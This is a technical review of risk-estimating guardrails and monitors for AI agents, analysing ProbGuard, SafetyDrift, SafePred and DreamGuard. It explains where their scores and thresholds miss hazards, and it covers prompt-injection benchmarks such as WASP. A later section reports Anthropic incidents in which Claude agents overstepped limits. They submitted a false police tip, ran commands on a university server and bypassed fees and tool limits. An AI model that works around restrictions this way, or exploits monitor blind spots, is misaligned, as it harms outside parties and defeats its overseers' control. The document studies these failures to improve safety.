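ProbGuard warned before every violation. Its longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but at that threshold it also raised false alarms on all the safe drives, so its alarms did not distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms but warned only once the predicted risk exceeded 70%. In one scenario, that warning came 0.01 seconds before the violation, less than the 0.1 seconds the calculation takes.

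An older monitor, REDriver, uses quantities such as speed or distance to measure how far the car is from breaking a rule. Compared with REDriver's strictest setting, ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 warned earlier in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two.

### How many runs a reliable chain needs

Wang and colleagues also calculate how many runs would put the computed probability within 10 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. Using raw frequencies requires 185 to 1,016 runs. A stronger guarantee, which covers many safety properties at once and uses the added counts, takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. They chose 30 runs to test whether the monitor is useful with little data, and acknowledge that this is too few to certify a chain. Even if all 30 runs of an agent end safely, its true failure rate could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence.

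The driving chains cannot realistically get the stronger guarantee, because the car stays in the same state on more than 99.9% of steps and tiny errors in the remaining probabilities greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a violation and the same chance of ending the drive safely, so the eventual risk is 50%. If the program estimates the chance of a violation at 2 in 100,000 per step, it will estimate the eventual risk at 67%.

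The theorem behind the smaller requirement covers only the probability of failure from the start of a run, where a chain adds little. If every recorded run starts in the same state and ends in either a violation or a safe finish, a chain built from raw transition frequencies gives exactly the share of recorded runs that ended in a violation, even if the agent's behaviour depends on its whole history. A monitor needs the chain for states in the middle of a run, where dependence on history can make its estimates wrong.

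### SafetyDrift on office and technical tasks

SafetyDrift tracks agents that use files, code and email. Its state records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules reduce the 60 combinations to five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, an agent reaches "violated" if it has accessed sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible.

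Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded 357 runs of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks. They used 285 runs to estimate the transition probabilities and 72 to test the monitor. Each of the four task categories has its own chain and threshold. Before an action, the monitor looks up the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps and intervenes if this exceeds the threshold. Dhodapkar and Pishori give confidence intervals for the transition probabilities but no guarantee for the resulting risk.

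| Monitor | Violating runs detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Claude Haiku, judging one step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku, with the last three steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |

SafetyDrift's warnings came 3.7 steps before the violation on average. However, a simpler rule that flags every communication and data-handling run, whatever the agent does, would probably flag runs equally well. Across the whole dataset, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs, 80 of 100 data-handling runs, and 6 of 157 runs on system administration and debugging. If the test runs have the same proportions, the simpler rule detects 36 of 38 violating runs (94.7%) and flags 4 of 34 safe ones (11.8%), the same rates as SafetyDrift. The experiment shows that the task category predicts violations, but it gives little evidence that the chain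 can distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones within a category.

The labels are also uncertain, because the program that assigns them can detect that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email contained. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that an agent that removed the private details first would still count as violating, which may inflate the 100% rate for communication tasks.

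They also report that every agent will eventually violate safety if it runs unsupervised for long enough. This is because their chain, like the first version of the three-state example, has no state for a finished task, so a violation is the only possible end. They note that real agents finish and stop, which is why they base the monitor on a limited number of steps.

### One score for different histories

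Suppose two equally common histories lead to the same safety state. The true risk is 0% after the first and 40% after the second, but the chain gives both a risk of 20%. A guardrail with a 25% limit passes the dangerous history, and one with a 15% limit blocks the harmless one. The estimate is therefore neither a lower bound, which would justify pruning, nor an upper bound, which would justify approval.

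More data would make the 20% estimate more precise but would not separate the two histories. Even as an average, the estimate is correct only while both histories remain equally common. If a planner always chooses the second history because it saves time, the true risk in that state is 40%.

In SafetyDrift's data, an agent at the mild level has a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps when all categories are combined, but the chance is 85.1% in communication tasks and below 5% in system administration and debugging. Combining the categories also makes the mild level look more dangerous than the critical level, which has a 29.5% chance, partly because mild states are especially common in the riskier categories.

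Separate chains for each category solve this problem, but histories can also differ within a category. Dhodapkar and Pishori predicted the next state with 75.3% accuracy from the current state alone, 81.6% with the previous state as well, and 83.6% with the two previous states. A statistical test rejected the assumption that only the current state matters. They argue that a monitor using only the current state is still good enough, because one that also remembers the previous state had the same detection and false-alarm rates. The matching rates are weak support for this if the task category alone can produce them.

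Wang and colleagues acknowledge that omitting relevant history from the states can bias the risk estimates, and that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover this error. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DreamGuard* that both systems depend on hand-designed states. Their own guardrail learns its state from data.

A more cautious program could store the lowest and highest risk among the histories in each state. In the example these are 0% and 40%, so with a limit of 25%, neither pruning nor approval would be justified. These extremes are hard to find when the program cannot tell the histories apart.

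Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, address part of this problem. They treat the system's true state as hidden and learn a range for each transition probability. Their monitor then reports the highest average risk consistent with these ranges and its observations so far. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, it never reports less risk than an ideal monitor would. But the ideal monitor also reports an average over everything that could have produced the observations. If it can't distinguish the two histories, it reports 20%, and a "cautious" monitor may do the same. Skurka and colleagues note that even the ideal monitor can misjudge the risk.

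Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, compute an upper bound for a different kind of uncertainty, which arises when security rules rely on fallible components such as a detector of personal information. The bound holds however the components' failures are correlated. If two detectors each miss 5% of leaks, both would miss 0.25% of leaks if their failures were independent, but the figure could be as high as 5% if they miss the same ones. Such a bound can justify approval as long as the individual failure rates are correct.

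### The recorded agent and the deployed agent

Even with well-chosen states, a Markov chain fitted to an agent's records estimates the risk under that agent's policy, because each transition probability combines the agent's choices with the environment's responses. This risk can be lower than the risk under a new agent's policy.

Suppose the recorded agent visited a state 1,000 times and reached a violation at the next step 10 times, or 1% of the time. The developer then installs a new model that does so 10% of the time. If the program keeps adding to the same counts, after 100 more visits it will have recorded about 20 violations in 1,100 visits, for an estimate of 1.8%.

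Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded 19 runs with Claude Haiku to check whether their results hold for another model. Haiku moved from the mild level to a violation on 11.6% of steps, compared with 11.9% for Claude Sonnet on the same tasks. They suggest the structure of the task matters more than the model, but say 19 runs are too few to confirm this. Both models also come from the same developer, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a very different agent would behave.

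The guardrail can change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the recorded agent leaked data only by email. If the guardrail blocks the email, the agent may try to finish the task by writing a script that uploads the file. A chain estimated from raw frequencies gives this step a probability of zero. ProbGuard's added counts make the probability positive, but its value depends on how often the recorded agent visited the state, not on how likely a blocked agent is to try a script.

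ProbGuard's warning threshold does not cap the risk of the agent that receives the warnings. In the household results, 14.1% of outcomes were unsafe with warnings at θ = 0.9, although that threshold corresponds to a predicted risk of 10%. The agent could ignore a warning or respond with a new plan that was also unsafe.

ProbGuard does not update its chain after deployment, and Wang and colleagues leave this to future work. In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) proposes to keep learning while the agent works, because a proof made before deployment may not hold under real conditions. The program records each action and its result, updates the transition probabilities, and recalculates the risk. Koohestani applies this proof of concept to an agent that repairs software. Giving recent runs more weight would help such a program detect changes in the agent sooner, but it would still learn about a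 new kind of violation mainly by observing one.

Baheri and Wei's bound avoids this delay because it holds for any agent behind their filter, but the filter may block actions that the recorded agent would have taken safely.

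## Risk predicted by learned world models: SafePred and DreamGuard

ProbGuard and SafetyDrift depend on states that a developer designs by hand. SafePred and DreamGuard, two guardrails from 2026, instead use a learned world model to predict the consequences of an action. SafePred uses a language model to describe those consequences in words, while DreamGuard uses a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the agent's history. Both compare a risk score with a threshold before each action. Neither score is a reliable lower or upper bound on the probability of harm, but a guardrail can reduce harm without such a bound.

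### Reactive and predictive guardrails

A reactive guardrail judges whether an action looks safe in the current situation. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets up a programming project by changing the computer's main version of Python. A reactive guardrail would probably allow this because it fixes the immediate problem, but the change can break other programs that need the old version. A predictive guardrail also considers such delayed effects. *JANUS* (2026) describes another predictive guardrail, trained both to recognise current risks and to anticipate later unsafe outcomes.

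### How SafePred screens an action

SafePred is for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Before each action, its language model receives:

- a text description of the screen
- the proposed action
- the user's task
- a list of safety policies
- the agent's most recent steps (up to seven in the experiments)
- the agent's current plan

A language model extracts the policies from safety documents. SafePred adds a general policy that every action should serve the user's task.

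The model then writes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen and a long-term prediction of whether the action will advance the task, create an obstacle that may be irreversible, or lead away from the goal. In one case, an agent was about to run a script with administrator rights. The short-term prediction was that a password prompt would appear and the agent would type the word "password". The long-term prediction was that the command would probably fail and block the task.

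Next, the model lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule converts this list into a score r. SafePred keeps only the actions with r at most a threshold τ, and the agent carries out one of them. If no action passes, the model generates an explanation of the problem and a suggested alternative. The agent then revises its plan and proposes new actions, up to a maximum number of attempts. In the password case, the agent stopped at the prompt and let the user type the password. The published algorithm does not specify what happens when the attempts run out.

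A guardrail could instead predict the screen after each of the next several actions and check every predicted screen. Chen and colleagues avoid such multi-step rollouts for two reasons. World models usually learn to predict only the next state, so errors build up over several steps. An attacker or a change in the environment can also introduce a danger at any time, including after the last predicted step. SafePred therefore uses a single judgement about long-term effects.

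*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used recorded runs to compare two ways of predicting whether an action up to five steps ahead would be unsafe. Models predicted this either directly or through a rollout, which first predicts the steps in between. Neither approach was consistently better, and avoiding rollouts did not make distant risks easy to predict. With both approaches, several models detected a much smaller share of the unsafe actions beyond the current step, even when their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy can stay stable in this case because most actions are safe.

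### SafePred on OS-Harm and WASP

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks. OS-Harm consists of desktop tasks in which the agent may follow planted instructions or cause harm through its own mistakes. In WASP, GitHub and Reddit pages contain text meant to redirect the agent. The agent in both benchmarks was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which proposed one action at a time. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent complied with the safety policies and the percentage it completed.

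| Protection | OS-Harm, complied | OS-Harm, completed | WASP, complied | WASP, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| General safety prompt | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| Policies shown to the agent | 92.0 | 17.0 | 89.3 | 61.9 |
| HarmonyGuard (reactive) | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

SafePred's compliance was at least 97.6% on both benchmarks, WASP and OS-Harm. It also completed more tasks than HarmonyGuard, by 21.4 percentage points on WASP and 11 on OS-Harm, with both systems using Qwen3-Max. A language model judged compliance on both benchmarks and completion on OS-Harm, while fixed rules determined completion on WASP.

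These results provide little evidence about long-term prediction, because Chen and colleagues classify every WASP attack as a short-term risk. They identify 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, but the unprotected agent already complied in 41 of these, and SafePred raised this to 44. They report that the agent with SafePred completed 35% of these tasks, but that is its completion rate for the whole benchmark. The overall and short-term results together imply 25%, or 11 tasks, compared with 10 for the unprotected agent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks rarely represent delayed harm.

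SafePred was only slightly better than reactive guardrails at labelling individual WASP actions as safe or unsafe, with 90.6% accuracy compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard. Much of its advantage in complete runs may therefore come from the advice it gives after rejecting an action. The general policy probably helps too, since it lets SafePred interrupt agents that are stuck as well as those about to cause harm.

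### DreamGuard's recurrent state and two scores

DreamGuard makes its predictions in numbers instead of words. A language model converts the task, each observation and each proposed action into lists of numbers, and a recurrent network condenses the history into a fixed-size state. The network updates this state at every step instead of reprocessing the transcript, so long runs do not slow it down. Lin and colleagues first trained it to predict the next observation and then to recognise risk.

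Before each action, DreamGuard works as follows:

1. Update the state with the latest observation.
2. Predict the state that would follow the proposed action.
3. Use the predicted state to compute an immediate-hazard score, for harm from the action itself, and a prefix-risk score, for signs that the run is heading towards harm.
4. Average the prefix-risk scores so far in two ways, once over the last few steps and once over the whole run with more weight on recent steps.
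5. Combine the immediate-hazard score with the two averages.

The combination uses a "noisy-or" formula. Leaving out the weights that DreamGuard gives each term, it is

S = 1 − (1 − immediate hazard)(1 − first average)(1 − second average).

If the immediate-hazard score is 0.1 and both averages are 0.3, S is 0.56. S would be the probability of harm if the three numbers were the probabilities of independent causes. But both averages come from the same prefix-risk scores, so the formula counts much of the same evidence twice.

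DreamGuard blocks the action if the immediate-hazard score reaches one threshold and holds it if S reaches another. Either decision stops the action before the agent carries it out.

### A training target that fades with distance

Lin and colleagues trained the prefix-risk score on runs in which the first harmful step was marked. For a step that comes d steps before the harmful one, the target is

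exp(−(d − 1)/1.5) for d = 1, 2 or 3.

The target is 1 at the harmful step itself and 0 more than three steps before it.

| Steps before the harmful one | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training target | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0 |

If a history is certain to end in harm four steps later, its failure probability is 1 but its target is 0. The score therefore understates distant harm by design, and more training data would not correct this.

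The network cannot know exactly when harm will occur, so its best output for a history is the average target over all runs that share that history. With perfect training, the score would be

P(harm now or at the next step) + 0.51 · P(harm in two steps) + 0.26 · P(harm in three steps).

This score can rank histories in the wrong order. Suppose one history always leads to harm, two steps later in half the runs and six steps later in the other half. Its score is only 0.26. Another history leads to harm at the next step in 30% of runs and is otherwise safe. Its score is 0.30, so it looks more dangerous than the first.

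Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, analyse a similar effect. They express the risk under a policy as an expected total cost, where reaching an error state costs 1 and everything else costs 0. Shrinking the cost by a constant factor for each step of delay gives a discounted risk, which never exceeds the true risk and gives more weight to nearby errors. DreamGuard's target shrinks by about half with each step back from one to three steps before the harm, and is zero any earlier.

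Geibel and Wysotzki suggest discounting to keep their learning algorithm from oscillating, but they also suggest keeping a second, undiscounted estimate to check whether the risk is within the limit. DreamGuard has no undiscounted estimate. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) notes that discounting is common in learned safety estimates and is especially problematic when the aim is to guarantee that a system never fails.

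A fading target makes practical sense because, as Lin and colleagues point out, early evidence of a distant hazard is often weak, and a guardrail that reacted strongly to it could raise many false alarms.

### Thresholds set on safe runs

Lin and colleagues set both thresholds by conformal calibration, as PAC-CF does for pruning, but they calibrate on safe runs. They record the highest score in each run and choose the threshold so that the false-alarm rate on new safe runs stays close to or below a target.

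This limits false alarms but not missed hazards, because the calculation doesn't use the unsafe runs. If unsafe runs received the same scores as safe ones, a guardrail with a 5% false-alarm rate would miss 95% of the unsafe runs.

Even the limit on false alarms holds only for runs like those used in the calibration. Lin and colleagues calibrated DreamGuard on SafetyDrift's data, where it raised false alarms on 3.7% of the safe test runs. With the same thresholds, the rate on three other benchmarks for agent security was 9.8% (ASSE-Security), 13.6% (Agent Security Bench) and 29.4% (AgentDojo).

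### DreamGuard's results

Lin and colleagues highlight four results, which measure quite different things.

| Result | What it measures | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 96.3% | Unsafe runs in which DreamGuard first intervened before the harmful step | Recorded SafetyDrift runs |
| 72.92% | Unsafe cases with a safe outcome | Live agent, 48 cases |
| 90.38% | Harmless cases in which the agent remained useful | Live agent, 52 cases |
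| 25 ms | Average time per guardrail decision | Four benchmarks, one H100 GPU |

The 96.3% rate of early intervention does not hold for other kinds of task, and was 34.8% on ASSE-Security. In SafetyDrift's data, the task category alone predicts most violations, as the previous section showed. DreamGuard receives the task instruction, so it could learn to recognise the riskier categories without learning how risk develops during a run.

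The timing of its warnings fits this explanation. They came an average of 3.63 steps before the harmful step, so some came more than three steps before it, where the training target is zero. The network may have responded to the type of task, or it may have been unable to estimate how far away the harm was.

In the live test, GPT-5.1 used simulated tools for up to six steps per case. Without a guardrail, 9 of the 48 unsafe cases (18.75%) ended safely, and the agent was useful in 94.23% of the harmless ones. DreamGuard raised the number of safe outcomes to 35 (72.92%) but slightly reduced usefulness. TS-Guard, the next-best guardrail, reached 32 (66.67%) with the same usefulness as DreamGuard.

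Lin and colleagues set a low threshold for this test by targeting a false-alarm rate of 60%. The agent was still useful in 90.38% of the harmless cases, so DreamGuard disrupted these tasks much less often than the target would suggest.

SafePred did much worse in the same live test, with 41.67% safety and 67.31% usefulness. It was also far slower, taking 7 to 19 seconds per decision in the tests on recorded runs. Chen and colleagues designed SafePred for computer screens, but these tests used tool calls, so they mainly show that its results do not carry over to every kind of agent.

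### Neither a lower bound nor an upper bound

Chen and colleagues describe SafePred's score as the overall severity of the predicted risk, not a probability. In each of four published cases, SafePred gave the rejected action a score of 0.8, above the threshold of 0.7. One agent was about to email a stranger because of instructions planted in a document. Another kept clicking the same bookmark button, which wasted time but did no harm. Because the score has no fixed relation to the probability of failure, it cannot be added up along a plan as A* requires.

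If the scores are read as probabilities anyway, neither system meets any of the three requirements:

- **Admissibility.** SafePred's 0.8 for the harmless clicking overstates the lowest remaining risk. DreamGuard can make the same error because it learns from what recorded agents did next. Suppose those agents always sent an email after putting a password in the draft. A perfectly trained prefix-risk score would be 1 once the password is in the draft, but the lowest remaining risk is 0 because the agent can still delete the draft.
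- **Consistency.** Deleting the draft is harmless, yet it lowers DreamGuard's prefix-risk score from 1 to 0. A consistent estimate could not fall at all on a step without risk. SafePred's score can also fall from 0.8 to 0 when the agent replaces one harmless click with another.
- **Upper bound.** A SafePred score of zero means only that the language model named no violated policy, which can also happen when it fails to foresee the harm. DreamGuard's prefix-risk score is too low whenever the harm is far enough away.

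DreamGuard's target also moves in the wrong direction for an upper bound. It rises from 0 to 1 on a run that is certain to end in harm, whereas a supermartingale certificate must not rise on average before a failure. A planner that pruned on this score could discard the draft that the agent can still delete and keep a plan that is certain to cause harm six steps later.

The harm from wrongly rejecting an action depends on what happens next. With SafePred, the agent can try again and may still find a good plan, though repeated proposals also give the guardrail more chances to approve an unsafe one. DreamGuard stops at its first intervention and, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, does not suggest a safe alternative, so a false alarm can make the agent fail the whole task.

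### The case for a filter without bounds

A guardrail only needs to stop many harmful actions and few harmless ones. It does not need to find the best plan or prove that a plan is safe. Its score therefore has to separate harmful actions from harmless ones, but the scale of the score is irrelevant. If a developer halves every score and the threshold, the guardrail makes the same decisions, even though halving can turn an overestimate of risk into an underestimate. Admissibility, consistency and the upper-bound property all depend on the scale, so a guardrail can work well without them. This argument does not extend to a planner that adds the score to the risk already taken, as A* would.

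The live test of DreamGuard and SafePred's results on WASP support this defence. Zhao and colleagues' evidence is more mixed. They tested four models as agents with a SafePred-style gate, which checks each action and sends rejected ones back for revision. Each cell in the table shows the number without prediction, then the number with the gate.

| Agent's model | Digital tasks, safety score | Digital tasks, completion score | Household tasks completed safely |
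|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate improved safety on digital tasks for every model but used about 6.3 times as many tokens. On simulated household tasks, the share completed safely rose for one model and fell for three. When the agents could choose whether to consult the predictions and whether to follow them, safety on digital tasks improved for two models and declined for the other two.

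Zhao and colleagues also replaced the explanation in Qwen3.5-27B's feedback with irrelevant text, which raised the safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered completion by 10.5. They take this as evidence that the agent does not faithfully use the predictions. However, the gate still had the original risk judgement, so this result tests the explanation more than the prediction. When they reversed the judgement as well, the safety score rose to 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent can score well on safety by completing very few tasks, so a filter's safety score means little without its completion rate.

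A filter can have a guaranteed limit on its rate of missed hazards, whatever score it uses. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, calibrate warning systems on unsafe cases instead of safe ones, much like the harm version of PAC-CF outlined earlier. For example, with 19 unsafe runs of an AI agent, the threshold would be the lowest of the runs' peak scores before the harmful step. The probability that a new unsafe run gets no warning would then be at most 1/20.

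The score can be any function. A poor score leads to a very low threshold and many false alarms, but the limit on missed hazards still holds. Luo and colleagues confirmed this in experiments with deliberately worse scores. In tests on driver warnings and robotic grasping, many of their set-ups had false-alarm rates below 1%. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) also uses safe runs, which reduced false alarms for a simulated quadcopter without weakening the guarantee.

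A limit on the share of harmful runs the guardrail misses also gives an upper bound on the average rate of harm, if the developer knows how often the agent would cause harm without the guardrail. Suppose 2% of runs would end in harm and the guardrail misses at most 5% of those. If every warning prevents the harm, at most 0.1% of runs still end in harm. This bound can justify deploying the agent on similar tasks, but it does not show that any particular plan is safe.

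The misses may also occur together. Luo and colleagues note that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. A company that runs thousands of copies of one agent is in the same position.

The guarantee also requires new unsafe runs to resemble the recorded ones up to the first warning. This is realistic for DreamGuard, which does not affect the run before it first intervenes. SafePred prompts the agent for another action after each rejection, so the recorded runs would have to include these retries. The retries change whenever the developer changes the threshold.

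## Tasks without a goal state: Claude's unintended actions on live websites

Path-finding relies on four assumptions: the planner can recognise the goal, every step has a fixed cost and the costs add up, the planner has a complete list of actions and outcomes, and it can stop at no cost. All four can fail in an open-ended task, such as trying things out on websites. In October 2026, Anthropic reported several cases in which its Claude agents took unintended actions on other organisations' websites.

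### The incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and bypassed a limit on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal.

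In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July it came to a page about an unsolved murder, with a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information and had seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the website gave no such description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

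Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic shut down the automated test and added a validation step to future tests. It also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic thinks Claude was probably just producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone.

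### A goal that the planner can test

A* stops when it selects a goal node, where the remaining risk is zero. A task like Haiku's has no such node, because there is always another web page to visit. Without a goal node, a consistent estimate can overstate the lowest remaining risk, as it did for the agent that could wait forever before sending an email.

A developer could treat each page as a small task with its own goal. For a page with a form, the obvious test is whether the website accepted the submission, but a false tip passes that test too. The test also comes too early, because in A* the remaining risk at a goal is zero. A false tip can do harm weeks after the run has ended, for example if detectives spend time on it.

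### Fixed step costs that add up

Submitting a form is harmless on most pages but potentially serious on a police website. The risk depends on who receives the form and whether its contents are true. A planner can include these facts in the state only if someone realises beforehand that they matter.

The total harm from several submissions is not the sum of the harm from each. One false tip may end up in spam, but a thousand could overwhelm the people who read them. The risks are also correlated, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions is likely to repeat the mistake on other pages.

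Learning the costs from records would not have helped here. Any harm would have been to people outside the test, so nothing in the run showed that anything had gone wrong. If a developer had fitted a Markov chain like ProbGuard's to Anthropic's records in August, the run would probably have counted as evidence that submitting forms is safe.

### A complete list of actions and outcomes

The instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). A list of forbidden actions permits any action its author did not think of, whereas Baheri and Wei's filter assumes worst-case risk for actions missing from its logs. If those logs had contained no form submissions, the filter would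 probably have blocked the false tip, but also many harmless forms.

Unlisted actions can invalidate both kinds of bound. Suppose every listed way of doing a task has a risk between 5% and 10%. Then 5% is a lower bound on the lowest risk, and 10% is an upper bound on the risk of any permitted plan. If there is an unlisted way with a risk of 1%, the lower bound is too high, and a planner with a 3% limit wrongly prunes the task. If the agent finds an unlisted way with a risk of 40%, the upper bound is too low, and a planner with a 10% limit wrongly approves the task.

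In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, and ended up running commands on the university's server. Few developers would include that action in a list of ways to analyse data.

### Blocked routes and the option to stop

When a road is closed, A* removes it from the map and searches for the next-best route. This is sensible for a driver but often wrong for an agent that meets an access restriction. Most of the incidents follow this pattern, which Anthropic calls "persistence". When Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. The false tip is a different kind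 of failure, since nothing had blocked the agent.

A penalty for giving up does not solve the problem. Suppose that getting approval to pay a fee takes 10 units of effort, a workaround takes 8, and stopping carries a penalty of K. A planner that must reach the goal has an infinite K, so it chooses the workaround. If K is below 8, the planner stops. No value of K makes it ask for approval, because the workaround always takes less effort. A low K also makes the planner give up on difficult tasks that involve no restriction.

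The developer has to penalize the workaround itself. A fee blocks only the direct request for the data, but its purpose is to rule out the state of having the data without having paid. If the planner treats this state as a failure, every route to it is unacceptable, including routes that nobody has thought of. The agent can then only pay, ask or stop.

An agent working on live websites needs to understand what a restriction is for. A page may fail to load because the server is busy or because the owner has denied access, and trying another route is reasonable only in the first case.

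Knowing that the harm is real may not be enough to stop Claude. While assessing earlier, more serious incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic changed a transcript to make it more obvious that the systems in it were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, although it recognised that real harm had become more likely. In some of the original incidents, the models tried to stop. Anthropic considers behaviour like Mythos 5's unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

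Stopping can also do harm. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. But Claude could have left the police page without submitting the form and done no harm.

### Small risks over a long run

If each step fails with probability p, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the probability of at least one failure in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001, the cumulative risk is 9.5% after 100 steps, 63% after 1,000 and 99.995% after 10,000. A limit of 10% on that risk allows 105 steps, and a limit of 50% allows 692. Any limit below 100% eventually rules out every endless plan whose risk per step stays above some fixed positive number.

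Even a perfect estimate of the lowest remaining risk helps little when a task has no goal state. If the agent has to keep working, the estimate is 100% in every state, so the planner prunes every plan at the start. If the agent may wait forever without risk, the estimate is zero wherever waiting is possible, so the planner prunes almost nothing.

An endless plan can stay within a risk limit if its risk per step falls fast enough. If the risk at step t is 1% divided by t, the total risk passes 10% after about 21,000 steps and eventually approaches 100%. If the risk is 1% divided by t², the total never exceeds 1.7%. An agent that keeps visiting new websites is unlikely to reduce its risk that quickly.

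Discounting can hide the problem. Suppose p = 0.001 and a failure counts for 1% less with each step of delay. The discounted risk of an endless plan is then 0.001/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or 9.1%, which is within a limit of 10% even though the agent is certain to fail eventually.

Splitting the work into sessions does not help if each session starts with a fresh limit. A hundred independent sessions with a risk of 1% each have a combined risk of 63%. If the sessions are not independent, the combined risk can be anywhere from 1%, when they all fail together, to 100%, when no two ever fail together.

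These risks are only illustrations, because Anthropic's report gives no rates. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected.

Showing that the rate is low enough would also take a lot of data. For 100 independent sessions to have a total risk of at most 10%, each can have a risk of at most about 0.105%. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes about 2,840 sessions without any harm, and some harm may come to light only months later.

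Failure rates in tests may also differ from those in production. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true purpose or a false one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A failure rate from such tests is therefore not a reliable upper or lower bound on the rate in production.

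### What step-by-step rewards cannot express

A developer can train an agent by reinforcement learning instead of planning with costs. The agent receives a reward at each step and learns to maximise the expected total, usually with later rewards discounted. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, as A*'s costs do. Some tasks cannot be expressed with any Markov reward.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three ways of defining a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of an agent's possible sequences of states and actions. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also give polynomial-time algorithms that take a full description of the task and a finite environment, and either find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

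One of their examples has two states with two actions in each. Suppose the agent passes through both states and in each can either be careful or take a shortcut. The user accepts at most one shortcut and is otherwise indifferent. A reward that makes all three acceptable policies optimal must make both actions optimal in each state, which makes taking both shortcuts optimal too.

The developer can make the unacceptable policy score lowest by subtracting one point per shortcut. The policies then score 0, −1, −1 and −2, but this reward favours taking no shortcuts. If each shortcut also saves time worth two points, the agent takes both. When rewards are added up, an agent that gains from taking one shortcut also gains from taking another, unless the state records that it has already taken one.

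*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains an example in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. Similarly, two agents might never encounter an access restriction in their usual work, though one would stop if it did and the other would look for a workaround. Both earn the same rewards, so no reward function can rank the first agent higher. Records of their work would not distinguish them either.

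*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines a rule that closely resembles a risk limit. Each policy has two scores, which can stand for safety and usefulness. Any policy that meets a minimum for safety is better than any that misses it. Among policies that meet the minimum, the more useful one is better, and among those that miss it, the safer one is better.

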